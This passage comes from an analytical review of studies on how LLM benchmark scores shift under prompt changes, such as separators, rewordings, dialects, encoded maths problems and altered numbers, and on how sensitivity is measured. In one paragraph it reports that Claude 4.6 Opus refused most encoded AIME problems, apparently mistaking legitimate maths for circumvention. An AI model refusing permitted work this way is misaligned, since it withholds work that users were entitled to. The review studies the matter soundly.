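The ranking of formats also differed between models. If one format beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would be 50%. In about 14% of cases, changing the format reversed the comparison between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B by at least 2 points.

The spread between the best and worst formats tends to grow as more are tried, since a larger set is more likely to include a very good or very bad one. With 320 formats per task, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6 and 56, but the two models' answers were scored differently, so the comparison is rough.

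### Changing one character between examples

Two years later, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, made a much smaller change. A benchmark prompt often contains several solved examples before the actual question, normally with a line break between them. The researchers replaced this separator with each of 30 characters, such as a comma, a hash sign or an exclamation mark, and left everything else as it was. This is what happened on MMLU, with the spreads on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for comparison:

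| Model | Best separator on MMLU | Worst separator on MMLU | Spread, MMLU | Spread, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | line break, 52.0% | &, 33.7% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | !, 65.0% | #, 41.5% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | !, 60.2% | ?, 30.8% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | !, 80.2% | ), 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | @, 78.6% | ?, 33.0% | 45.6 | not listed |

GPT-4o did reasonably well with most separators but very badly with at least one, which makes it look the least robust. Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8, and its score with the question mark was about four standard deviations below that average. The paper describes the fluctuation on ARC as similar to that on MMLU, which overstates the similarity for three of the four models. On CommonsenseQA, however, the spread was 29 points for the smaller Llama model and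 40 for the larger one.

An ampersand between two examples may not make it clear where one ends and the next begins. Su and colleagues also tested a prompt with an added line that names the separator. This raised Qwen2.5's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9% and the smaller Llama's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%, but the same Llama gained only 3 points on MMLU. Unclear boundaries probably explain part of the loss, though a human reader would hardly need the extra line.

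### Added context and personas

Another way to alter a prompt is to add text that the answer doesn't depend on. Ackerman and colleagues did this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They put a random passage from the dataset before or after the relevant one. They averaged the results with those for typos and rewordings, so the effect of the extra passages alone is unknown.

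A *persona* is a line such as "You are an experienced geographer", placed before the question. It shouldn't change the answer when the question is what the capital of Australia is. In a request for advice or a story, though, a persona is an instruction about style and content, and the user may want it to change the response. Adding a persona therefore preserves the prompt's meaning only when the question has one correct answer that doesn't depend on the speaker.

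### Rewording the instructions

People write natural rewordings but work slowly, so most large studies use another model to write them. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo in three ways. In the first, it rephrased an existing instruction directly. In the second, it described the task and then wrote new instructions from the description. In the third, it did the same over three separate requests that also drew on worked examples.

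The full study covered 39 tasks and 20 models, 16 of them open and four from OpenAI. People wrote the instructions for 14 of the tasks, in case the models had already seen machine-written rewordings in training. The team used Kendall's *W* to measure how similar the models' rankings were across instructions. It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every instruction and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 for simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 for a set of harder reasoning tasks. It varied about as widely for the human-written instructions, from 0.32 to 0.91.

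The harder tasks may have had more stable rankings because the researchers added an example of the expected answer format to each of those prompts. An example should reduce the instability if part of it comes from models misunderstanding how to answer. The researchers also left out the smallest models.

Some of the rewordings that mattered most were tiny:

| Model | Change | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
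| Falcon 7B | "does not contain the letter" → "does not have the letter" | 81% → 19% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | the same change, in an instruction starting with "Please" | 62% → 88% |
| Nous-Hermes 13B | full stop at the end of the instruction → colon | 4% → 65% |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 'a rhyme for "cat", "hat" or "dog"?' → 'a rhyme for "cat": "hat" or "dog"?' | 8% → 85% |

The words in the last row are only an illustration. With the comma, the question can look like a list of three words, so the colon also makes it clearer. The other rows contain some noise too. Every score listed for the missing-letter task is a multiple of 1/26, which suggests one question per letter of the alphabet. If so, Falcon went from 21 correct answers to 5, which is unlikely to be chance, but Flan-T5's change from 16 to 23 is less convincing.

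The OpenAI models did better with the benchmark's original instruction than with the average rewording in 72.5% of cases. Published scores from a single wording may therefore somewhat overstate performance for users who phrase things differently, at least with models of that generation.

The human-written instructions came from Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for MMLU and for tasks from BIG-bench, and collected 319 in total. They compared these with instructions from the collections used to fine-tune the models:

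| Model | Instructions seen in fine-tuning | New instructions | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

The paper reports an average loss of more than five points, but these figures average just under four. The differences between kinds of task were larger. Alpaca 7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% when sorting texts into several categories, while T0++ gained slightly on MMLU.

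In another test, Sun and colleagues gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 familiar instructions from a different task with the same form of answer. On average, these worked better than new instructions that described the task correctly. Performance apparently depended more on the instruction's familiarity than on its content. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and their developers fine-tuned them on far narrower sets of instructions than current assistants receive, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

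### Prompts closer to those of real users

Newer studies try to imitate how particular groups of people write. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard American English according to documented grammatical features of other varieties. For African American English, it turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The researchers altered only the questions, not the answer options or supporting passages.

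Of the six varieties they tested, Singaporean English lowered accuracy on BoolQ the most:

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Singaporean English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 71.3% | 67.8% | 66.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.4% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.7% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Pan and colleagues emphasise a much larger figure, a reduction of up to 20%. They count only the questions that a model answered correctly in standard English, which leaves out wrong answers that became right. On MMLU, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on both the standard and Singaporean versions, but it lost 21.5 points by this count. A score of 34% on four-option questions involves a lot of guessing, and guesses change easily when the wording changes.

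Single rules also had noticeable effects. Replacing "there" with "it", as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", lowered accuracy by about 3 points on the questions where the rule applied. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no to "can you drive with a beer in texas" but answered yes when "you" was changed to "y'all".

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had the model Qwen3-32B translate them into English at set levels of fluency. They gave the model a level from 1 to 4 for each of five aspects of writing: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. This produced 190,911 variants, and they ran 34 open models on a sample of 5,000.

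These requests have no single correct answer, so another model graded each response from 1 to 5. Responses scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each extra level of fluency in one aspect of the prompt, and content and mechanics mattered most. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the relationship is linear, going from the lowest to the highest level in the most important aspect would add about 0.4 points, as much as a hundredfold increase in model size. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes, but their responses tended to share a prompt's poor organisation or limited vocabulary.

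In medicine, the style of a message could change a model's treatment decision. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered realistic clinical texts and found that non-clinical information influenced models' decisions. They also examined how the changes differed between gender groups. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, which have little in common with judging how serious a patient's case is. It is also harder to reword a patient's message than an exam question without changing its meaning. A careful doctor might reasonably respond differently to "I think I had a fever" than to "I had a fever".

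### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

If an alteration changes the question, a different answer does not show that the model is fragile. Sclar and colleagues avoided this problem by using a grammar that never changes the words of the text. Rewording can change the meaning, so someone has to compare the two versions.

Human checks are the most direct way to test whether an alteration keeps the meaning, but people don't always agree. Mizrahi and colleagues had a second person judge 375 of their machine-written instructions. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for the simple language tasks and 0.49 for the harder reasoning tasks. Zhou and colleagues had people rate how well 100 of their translations preserved the meaning. The average was 4.13 out of 5, and the ratings had little connection to fluency level. However, the instruction for the lowest level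 of content asked for ideas that are vague, off-topic or insufficient. Prompts written that way probably give the model less useful information, so I would not count the effect of content as an effect of form.

Automatic checks scale better, but they can miss changes in meaning. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had two models reword 11,469 trivia questions nine times each. Their procedure calls for filtering out variants that aren't similar to the original or don't ask for the same information. They then graded the responses against the original answer. In one of their published examples, "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet". The model answered "Sudan's confluence", which counted as wrong because the expected answer was still Khartoum.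 The new question no longer asks for a city, so the answer is vague but hardly an error.

Similarity scores are unlikely to catch such cases, because the two sentences share nearly all their words. Keeping only the variants that some strong model still answers correctly would also remove genuine failures, which researchers want to find.

Zhou and colleagues gave the grading model a good translation of the original request. This prevents it from rewarding a response to a misunderstood question, but a model that follows a distorted prompt can lose points for the translator's mistake.

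A few bad variants matter less for averages than for individual examples. Mizrahi and colleagues' model rankings barely changed when they removed the incorrect instructions (Kendall's tau of at least 0.95, excluding one task with a probable scoring error). Stricter filtering also has a drawback. Ackerman and colleagues kept their machine-written rewordings close to the originals to preserve the meaning, and acknowledge that this made the rewordings conservative. Small drops in performance on such variants therefore don't rule out larger drops on freer rewordings.

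### Which of these prompts are unfamiliar?

A question with one or two typos or extra spaces probably still falls within the pretraining distribution, but one with an error in every other word is much less likely to. Layouts can also fall inside or outside the distribution. Sclar and colleagues took their separators and numbering styles from formats that people use, but a model may never have seen some combinations of them.

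Fluent rewordings are better compared with the instructions used in fine-tuning, and Sun and colleagues found some evidence that similarity to those instructions matters. In the models' internal representations, the new MMLU instructions were closer to familiar ones than the new BIG-bench instructions were, and most of the performance drops on MMLU were also smaller.

Among these studies, only that of Pan and colleagues measured perplexity before and after the change. They used a model trained on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The results for SciQ, a set of science exam questions, show how far perplexity and accuracy can diverge:

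| Version of the questions | Perplexity | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | 47 | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Chicano English | 94 | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Appalachian English | 153 | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Southern English | 224 | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| African American English | 241 | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Indian English | 493 | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| Singaporean English | 1,196 | 96.1% | 94.7% |

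Accuracy falls as perplexity rises, as expected if unfamiliar text is harder for the models, but the effect is small. GPT-4o-mini lost less than 2 points on Singaporean English, even though perplexity increased about 25-fold. These questions are easy for both models, so they can handle some odd wording. The perplexities probably also overstate how unusual real dialect writing is, because Multi-VALUE is designed to apply uncommon features more often than speakers do.

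Unaltered prompts can be unusual too. The original BoolQ questions, which people had typed into Google in lower case, had a perplexity of about 400, higher than that of most dialect versions of SciQ. This may be partly because the questions are short.

Unfamiliarity explains Su and colleagues' results with different separators less well. Line breaks are surely the most common separator between examples in training text, yet three of the five models did best on MMLU with an exclamation mark and GPT-4o did best with an at sign, which rarity alone would not produce.

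## Alterations that encode the text or change the details of the problem

Typos and rewordings leave most of a prompt looking like ordinary English. To move further from familiar text, researchers can encode a problem so that the model has to decode it before solving it. They can also keep the plain English and change the numbers, names or conditions. Both methods can make the task harder as well as less familiar, so it is difficult to tell which change caused a drop in performance.

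### Encoding a problem and supplying the rule

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took the problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and applied 13 fixed transformations to them. A short program can reverse each transformation exactly, so an encoded problem still contains everything in the original. The prompt explains the rule in plain English and tells the model to decode the text first and then solve the problem. The transformations fall into four groups:

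- Three change or pad the words. One inserts "not not" before words (the only one without an explanation), one swaps words for their opposites and defines the swaps, and one wraps terms in empty labels, so that "number" becomes "2(number)".
- Three mix the problem with a second one, alternating by line, by word or by character. The model has to solve only the first.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the characters within each word.
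- Four arrange the characters in a grid: in a zigzag (the rail fence cipher), around the edge of a rectangle, or in a "snake" that runs back and forth along the rows or up and down the columns.

Take the problem "Find 7 times 12", with the answer 84. Reversing the words gives "12 times 7 Find", and reversing the characters in each word gives "dniF 7 semit 21". Alternating its words with those of "Name a colour" gives "Find Name 7 a times colour 12 Name". The two snakes look like this, with a dot for each space:

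```
Along the rows    Along the columns
Find·             F7·s·
mit·7             i·te1
es·12             ndim2
```

The encoded text in the second grid runs down the first column (F, i, n), up the second (d, space, 7), down the third, and so on.

Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, sampling 8 answers per problem from the proprietary models and 16 from the open ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus ran at their highest reasoning settings. These are some of the average drops:

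| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus (Anthropic) | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B (Nvidia) | 53% |

The drops are apparently shares of the original accuracy, not percentage points, because some single transformations have a drop of 100%.

Claude's result has a different cause from the others. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and Golikov and colleagues attribute its drop to these refusals, not to faulty reasoning. The 52% is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude can decode or solve such problems. The researchers suspect that safety filters mistook the encoded text for an attempt to get around the model's restrictions, but did not test this.

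All the models did relatively well with the changed words, but the open models did much worse when the transformation broke words into characters. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the problems when the prompt interleaved two problems character by character or encoded the text with the rail fence cipher.

### Does decoding make the problem harder?

Golikov and colleagues argue that their transformations keep the difficulty constant, since anyone with a pen, paper and the rule could decode the text. The mathematics is the same, but decoding adds a step in which the model can make mistakes. In the example above, a model that failed to reverse the last word of "dniF 7 semit 21" would correctly multiply 7 by 21 and answer 147 instead of 84.

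Small error rates also add up over a long text. If a model decodes each character correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it decodes a 400-character problem perfectly 67% of the time. At 99% per character, that falls to under 2%. Many errors are harmless because the surrounding words make the meaning clear, but a wrong digit usually changes the answer.

On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the snake ran along the rows and 65% when it ran along the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. Both grids contain the same mathematics and the same characters, so Gemini's 34-point gap must come from the decoding and its side effects.

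The alterations also make responses longer. The researchers stopped each response at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column snake, which suggests the limit was not its main problem there.

A fairer test would also score the decoded text separately and compare accuracy on correctly decoded problems with accuracy on the originals. Golikov and colleagues report neither a decoding score nor results for people. The cipher experiments in *Embers of Autoregression* test only decoding, not whether models can solve the problems they decode.

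Golikov and colleagues ran one test without any encoding. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt, raised the token limit to 128,000 and scored only the last problem. All the open models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when it stood alone. In the models they examined internally, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last. The researchers conclude that a model's own earlier reasoning interferes with what follows. If so, a long decoding step could make a model worse at the mathematics after it, even when the decoding is perfect. The attention figures don't prove interference, though, because a model can attend to earlier text without that text harming its answer.

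Encoding a problem also doesn't rule out that the model remembers the answer. The AIME problems and solutions were public before the 2026 models came out, and a model that decodes the question can still give a remembered answer. The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are therefore good evidence that these models can decode unfamiliar text, but weaker evidence that they solve the problems by a general method.

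### New names and numbers in old problems

Changing a problem's numbers makes a remembered answer useless. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) does this with GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems that has probably leaked into many models' training data. It turns 100 of the benchmark's test questions into templates. In one question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, so there are 14 balls. Its template replaces each number with a variable that has a permitted range, and adds conditions that keep the answer a positive whole number. With 40 blocks, 25 animals, 35 rings and 200 toys, for example, the answer becomes 100.

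The team generated 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in total, and tested 25 models. Each prompt included eight worked examples. The team also made versions with extra conditions. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the answer is $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10, which changes the answer to $18. Another set added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

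| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

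The second column of scores doesn't support such a broad conclusion. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) points out that the scores on the originals come from only 100 questions, so they are uncertain. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of the original score is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or 3.2 points, so its 5.9-point drop is less than two standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found most drops significant because their test treated the original score as exact. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. The models as a group showed weak evidence of a decline.

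Two of those four significant results, one of the three declines and the only improvement, may not be real. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score and standard deviation on the new questions for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, and the figures for Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version also match each other. This looks like a copying error. In an appendix, they accept that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions.

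The second objection is that the new numbers are larger. The original toy problem has a total of 62 and 14 balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate the effect for this one template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right an estimated 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's drop in the table. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and the table shows no drop for that model.

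Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each question its own baseline difficulty, so it compares each original with its own variants. The difference was significant for 8 of the 20 models, including Phi-3.5-mini. If none of the 20 had a real difference, we would expect about one significant result at the 5% level.

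They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall. They corrected for this using the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, which is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 6.8 for the version with 200 toys. After this correction, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Phi-2, one of the eight, had no significant drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns.

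A drop can be real without being statistically significant, especially in a test with 100 original problems. But small drops in half a dozen older models, partly due to longer sums, are poor evidence about language models in general. Even in 2024, GPT-4o's score barely fell when the numbers in the problems were changed.

### Clauses that may or may not matter

Adding an irrelevant clause caused much larger drops, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant for every model. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

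A solver might reasonably assume that a detail in a school problem is there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it kept a clause stating that some of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one stating that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could easily change the player's score.

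On all 945 questions, the drops were close to those from 2024. On the 117 that passed, the drops were 0 to 2 points and none differed significantly from zero, including for the version of GPT-4o available when the original study came out. GPT-4o's large drop in 2024 may therefore have come more from the questions than from a weakness that newer models have overcome.

However, the filter could remove some genuine failures, because a clause that confuses language models may also look ambiguous to the language model that judges it. Human judgements of the same clauses would help check this. When a second model, Opus, did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops in accuracy were still indistinguishable from zero, which makes the result more convincing. But with 117 questions and an accuracy of around 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a small effect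 remains possible.

### Edits that break the solution method

New numbers normally leave the method of solving a problem unchanged. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, deliberately compared edits that do and don't. Twelve PhD students each edited problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and wrote two versions of each:

- In the simple version, the original method still works.
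- In the hard version, a small change to the text makes the original method fail, and the problem requires more advanced skills.

Both versions have new answers, and a second person checked each one. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person chosen must be in the middle, which is true of a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36.

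| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |

The 16.49-point drop for o1-mini in the abstract is the gap between the simple and hard versions. The drop from the originals to the hard versions is 15.8 points.

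All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. These problems are harder by design, so one would expect a drop even from a model that generalised perfectly but had limited ability. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for memorisation in the wrong solutions, focusing on problems where the model had solved an easier version. On the round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. In another case, the new question asked for the smallest solution, but o1-mini listed every solution, as the original had required.

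They read 20 errors from each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation, which would be eight and five errors. People also misread questions that resemble ones they know, so such errors don't necessarily mean that a model lacks a general method.

Giving the models the original problem and its solution as an example provides somewhat better evidence, because the difficulty of the hard problem stays the same. The example helped on some hard problems, but it also turned correct answers into wrong ones. For the large models, these new errors equaled 18–40% of the number of errors they made without the example. A familiar solution can apparently mislead a model, although some answers would also have changed by chance. Claude, for example, solved the round-table problem in only half of 20 repeated attempts.

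### Comparing problems from the training and test sets

The simple edits allow a cleaner comparison. MATH has a public training set, which many developers use, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out. If a simple edit mainly makes problems harder, accuracy should fall about equally on both. A drop that occurs only on the training problems suggests that the model remembered those particular items. These are the drops in percentage points, with a minus sign for a gain:

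| Model | Drop on problems from the training set | Drop on problems from the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMath 13B | 25.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| o1-mini | 0.6 | −2.6 |

MetaMath's results are very hard to explain without memorisation. Its accuracy on the training problems fell from 32% to 7%, about the same as its accuracy on the test problems. The results for Llama and GPT-4o also suggest memorisation, but with 164 training problems and 115 test problems, differences of a few points could be chance. Claude's and Gemini's accuracy fell by about the same amount on both sets. The edits may have made the problems slightly harder for them, or both sets may have been in their training data, since the test problems are public too.

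For the hard edits, comparing accuracy losses on the training and test problems can't show whether the cause is memorised methods or added difficulty. A method learned from the training problems may also apply to the test problems, so both sets would lose accuracy under either explanation.

### Predicting what a program returns

With computer programs, researchers can change the details and run the code to get the new correct answer. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) did this with CRUXEval, a benchmark in which the model is given a short Python function and an input and has to predict the output. For example, if the function adds "a" to a string, the input "x9j" gives "x9ja". The researchers generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions.

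GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% on the original inputs and 79.61% on the new ones, a drop of 19.5 points. It predicted the output correctly for every input of a function in only 56% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro and the small GPT-5 Nano hardly changed. The researchers also renamed variables, restructured the code and edited the instructions:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
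| Nothing | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Variable names | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Structure of the code | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Instructions | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Instructions and inputs | 76.0% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

The two rows with changed code come from a slightly different set of functions, on which the original scores were nearly the same.

Spiess and colleagues do not settle why GPT-5.2's score dropped. They suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed model and that compression might have made it more robust, but they did not test this. Their results make it unlikely that the drop occurred because the new inputs are harder, since GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on the original and new inputs when given the edited instructions. It did exceptionally well only when the function, the input and the instructions were all as published.

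The small model, GPT-5 Nano, may have done better than GPT-5.2 on the new inputs partly because of their default reasoning settings. The researchers used each model's default configuration, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that the model's default reasoning effort is "none". According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort, which would include GPT-5 Nano. The researchers also told the models to write only the answer. GPT-5.2 therefore probably had to predict the outputs without working through the code, while GPT-5 Nano could reason first.

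The reasoning setting doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 got 99% of the original questions right, because that run used the same setting. Memorisation might explain it, as CRUXEval has been public since 2024 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as the end of August 2025. But the edited instructions left the functions and inputs unchanged, so the model's recall would have to depend on the surrounding prompt as well. The run on the original questions may also have differed in some unnoticed way. Repeating all the runs with reasoning explicitly off, and then on, would show how much of the drop comes from the setting.

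Some new inputs made the functions crash, and the researchers scored these separately. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time with the original instructions, which ask for an output value and don't mention errors. When the instructions covered errors, it scored 81%, and Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 49% to 98%. Most of the failures came from instructions that no longer fitted the task, because the new inputs required a different kind of answer.

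Gemini 3 Pro's steady score on ordinary inputs is good evidence that it did not depend on remembering the published outputs. However, its training data may include many similar functions, so it might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of code. The new inputs may also be quite ordinary text. Neither this study nor those on mathematics problems measured perplexity before and after the change, so the drops in score can suggest that a model remembered particular items, but not that unfamiliar text caused the errors.

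## How sensitivity is scored, and when a drop misleads

The same test results can look very different depending on how researchers summarise them. GPT-5.2 was 80% accurate on the new inputs from Spiess and colleagues, which indicates how it does on a typical input. It got every input right for 56% of the functions, and that is the share for which someone could rely on it whatever the input.

### Five measures from one set of results

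Suppose a model answers four questions, each in its original form and in three variants:

| Question | Original | With typos | New layout | Reworded | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | right | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

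Let *A*₀ be the accuracy on the originals and *Ā* the average accuracy on the variants. The usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean drop | *A*₀ − *Ā* | 25 points |
| Relative drop | (*A*₀ − *Ā*) / *A*₀ | 33% |
| Spread | highest accuracy − lowest accuracy | 25 points |
| Flip rate | share of questions whose result changes under at least one variant | 50% |
| Worst-of-variants accuracy | share of questions answered correctly in every version | 25% |

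The mean drop doesn't show changes that cancel out. The model scores 50% both with typos and with the new layout, but it gets question 3 right in one case and question 4 in the other. If a variant changes as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the mean drop is zero.

Some published drops measure the worst case rather than the average. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite that alters existing benchmarks, reports the drop to the worst variant in each group. For Claude Opus 4.5, six ways of altering the words lowered the score by 3.2 points on average and 6.5 points in the worst case.

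The relative drop makes small losses look large when a model's original accuracy was low. A fall from 90% to 81% and one from 30% to 27% are both relative drops of 10%, although the first is nine percentage points and the second is three. The relative drop also ignores guessing. On questions with four options, where chance is 25%, a model that falls from 30% to 25% has a relative drop of only a sixth but has lost all the accuracy it had above chance.

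The spread depends only on the best and worst versions, so a single broken layout can make it large. It also tends to grow with the number of formats tested, as Sclar and colleagues' results showed.

Flip rates are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests yes-or-no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any rewording changes the model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the original result differs from the most common result across all versions. In the example above, question 4 would not count as a mismatch, because the model gets it right in three of the four versions.

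Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks, with questions that GPT-4.1 mini had reworded. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but the mismatch rate was as high as 23%. One of the highest rates was for Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, yet its accuracy was 16.9% whether they scored its original answers or its most common ones.

These mismatches include switches between a wrong answer and no answer, although the paper describes them as changes in correctness. Responses to factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3 0.6B had a mismatch rate of 9% on SimpleQA even though it scored 0.0% with both the original wording and the variants, so its mismatches can only have been switches between incorrect and not attempted.

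Worst-of-variants accuracy falls as researchers add variants. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, and the chances are independent, it gets all ten versions right about 60% of the time. Two such scores are comparable only if they use the same number and kind of variants. Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in *at least one* version, which they interpret as knowledge the model has but doesn't always retrieve. This share rises with the number of versions, partly through luck. Someone guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five versions right about 76% of the time.

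### POSIX and the probability of responses

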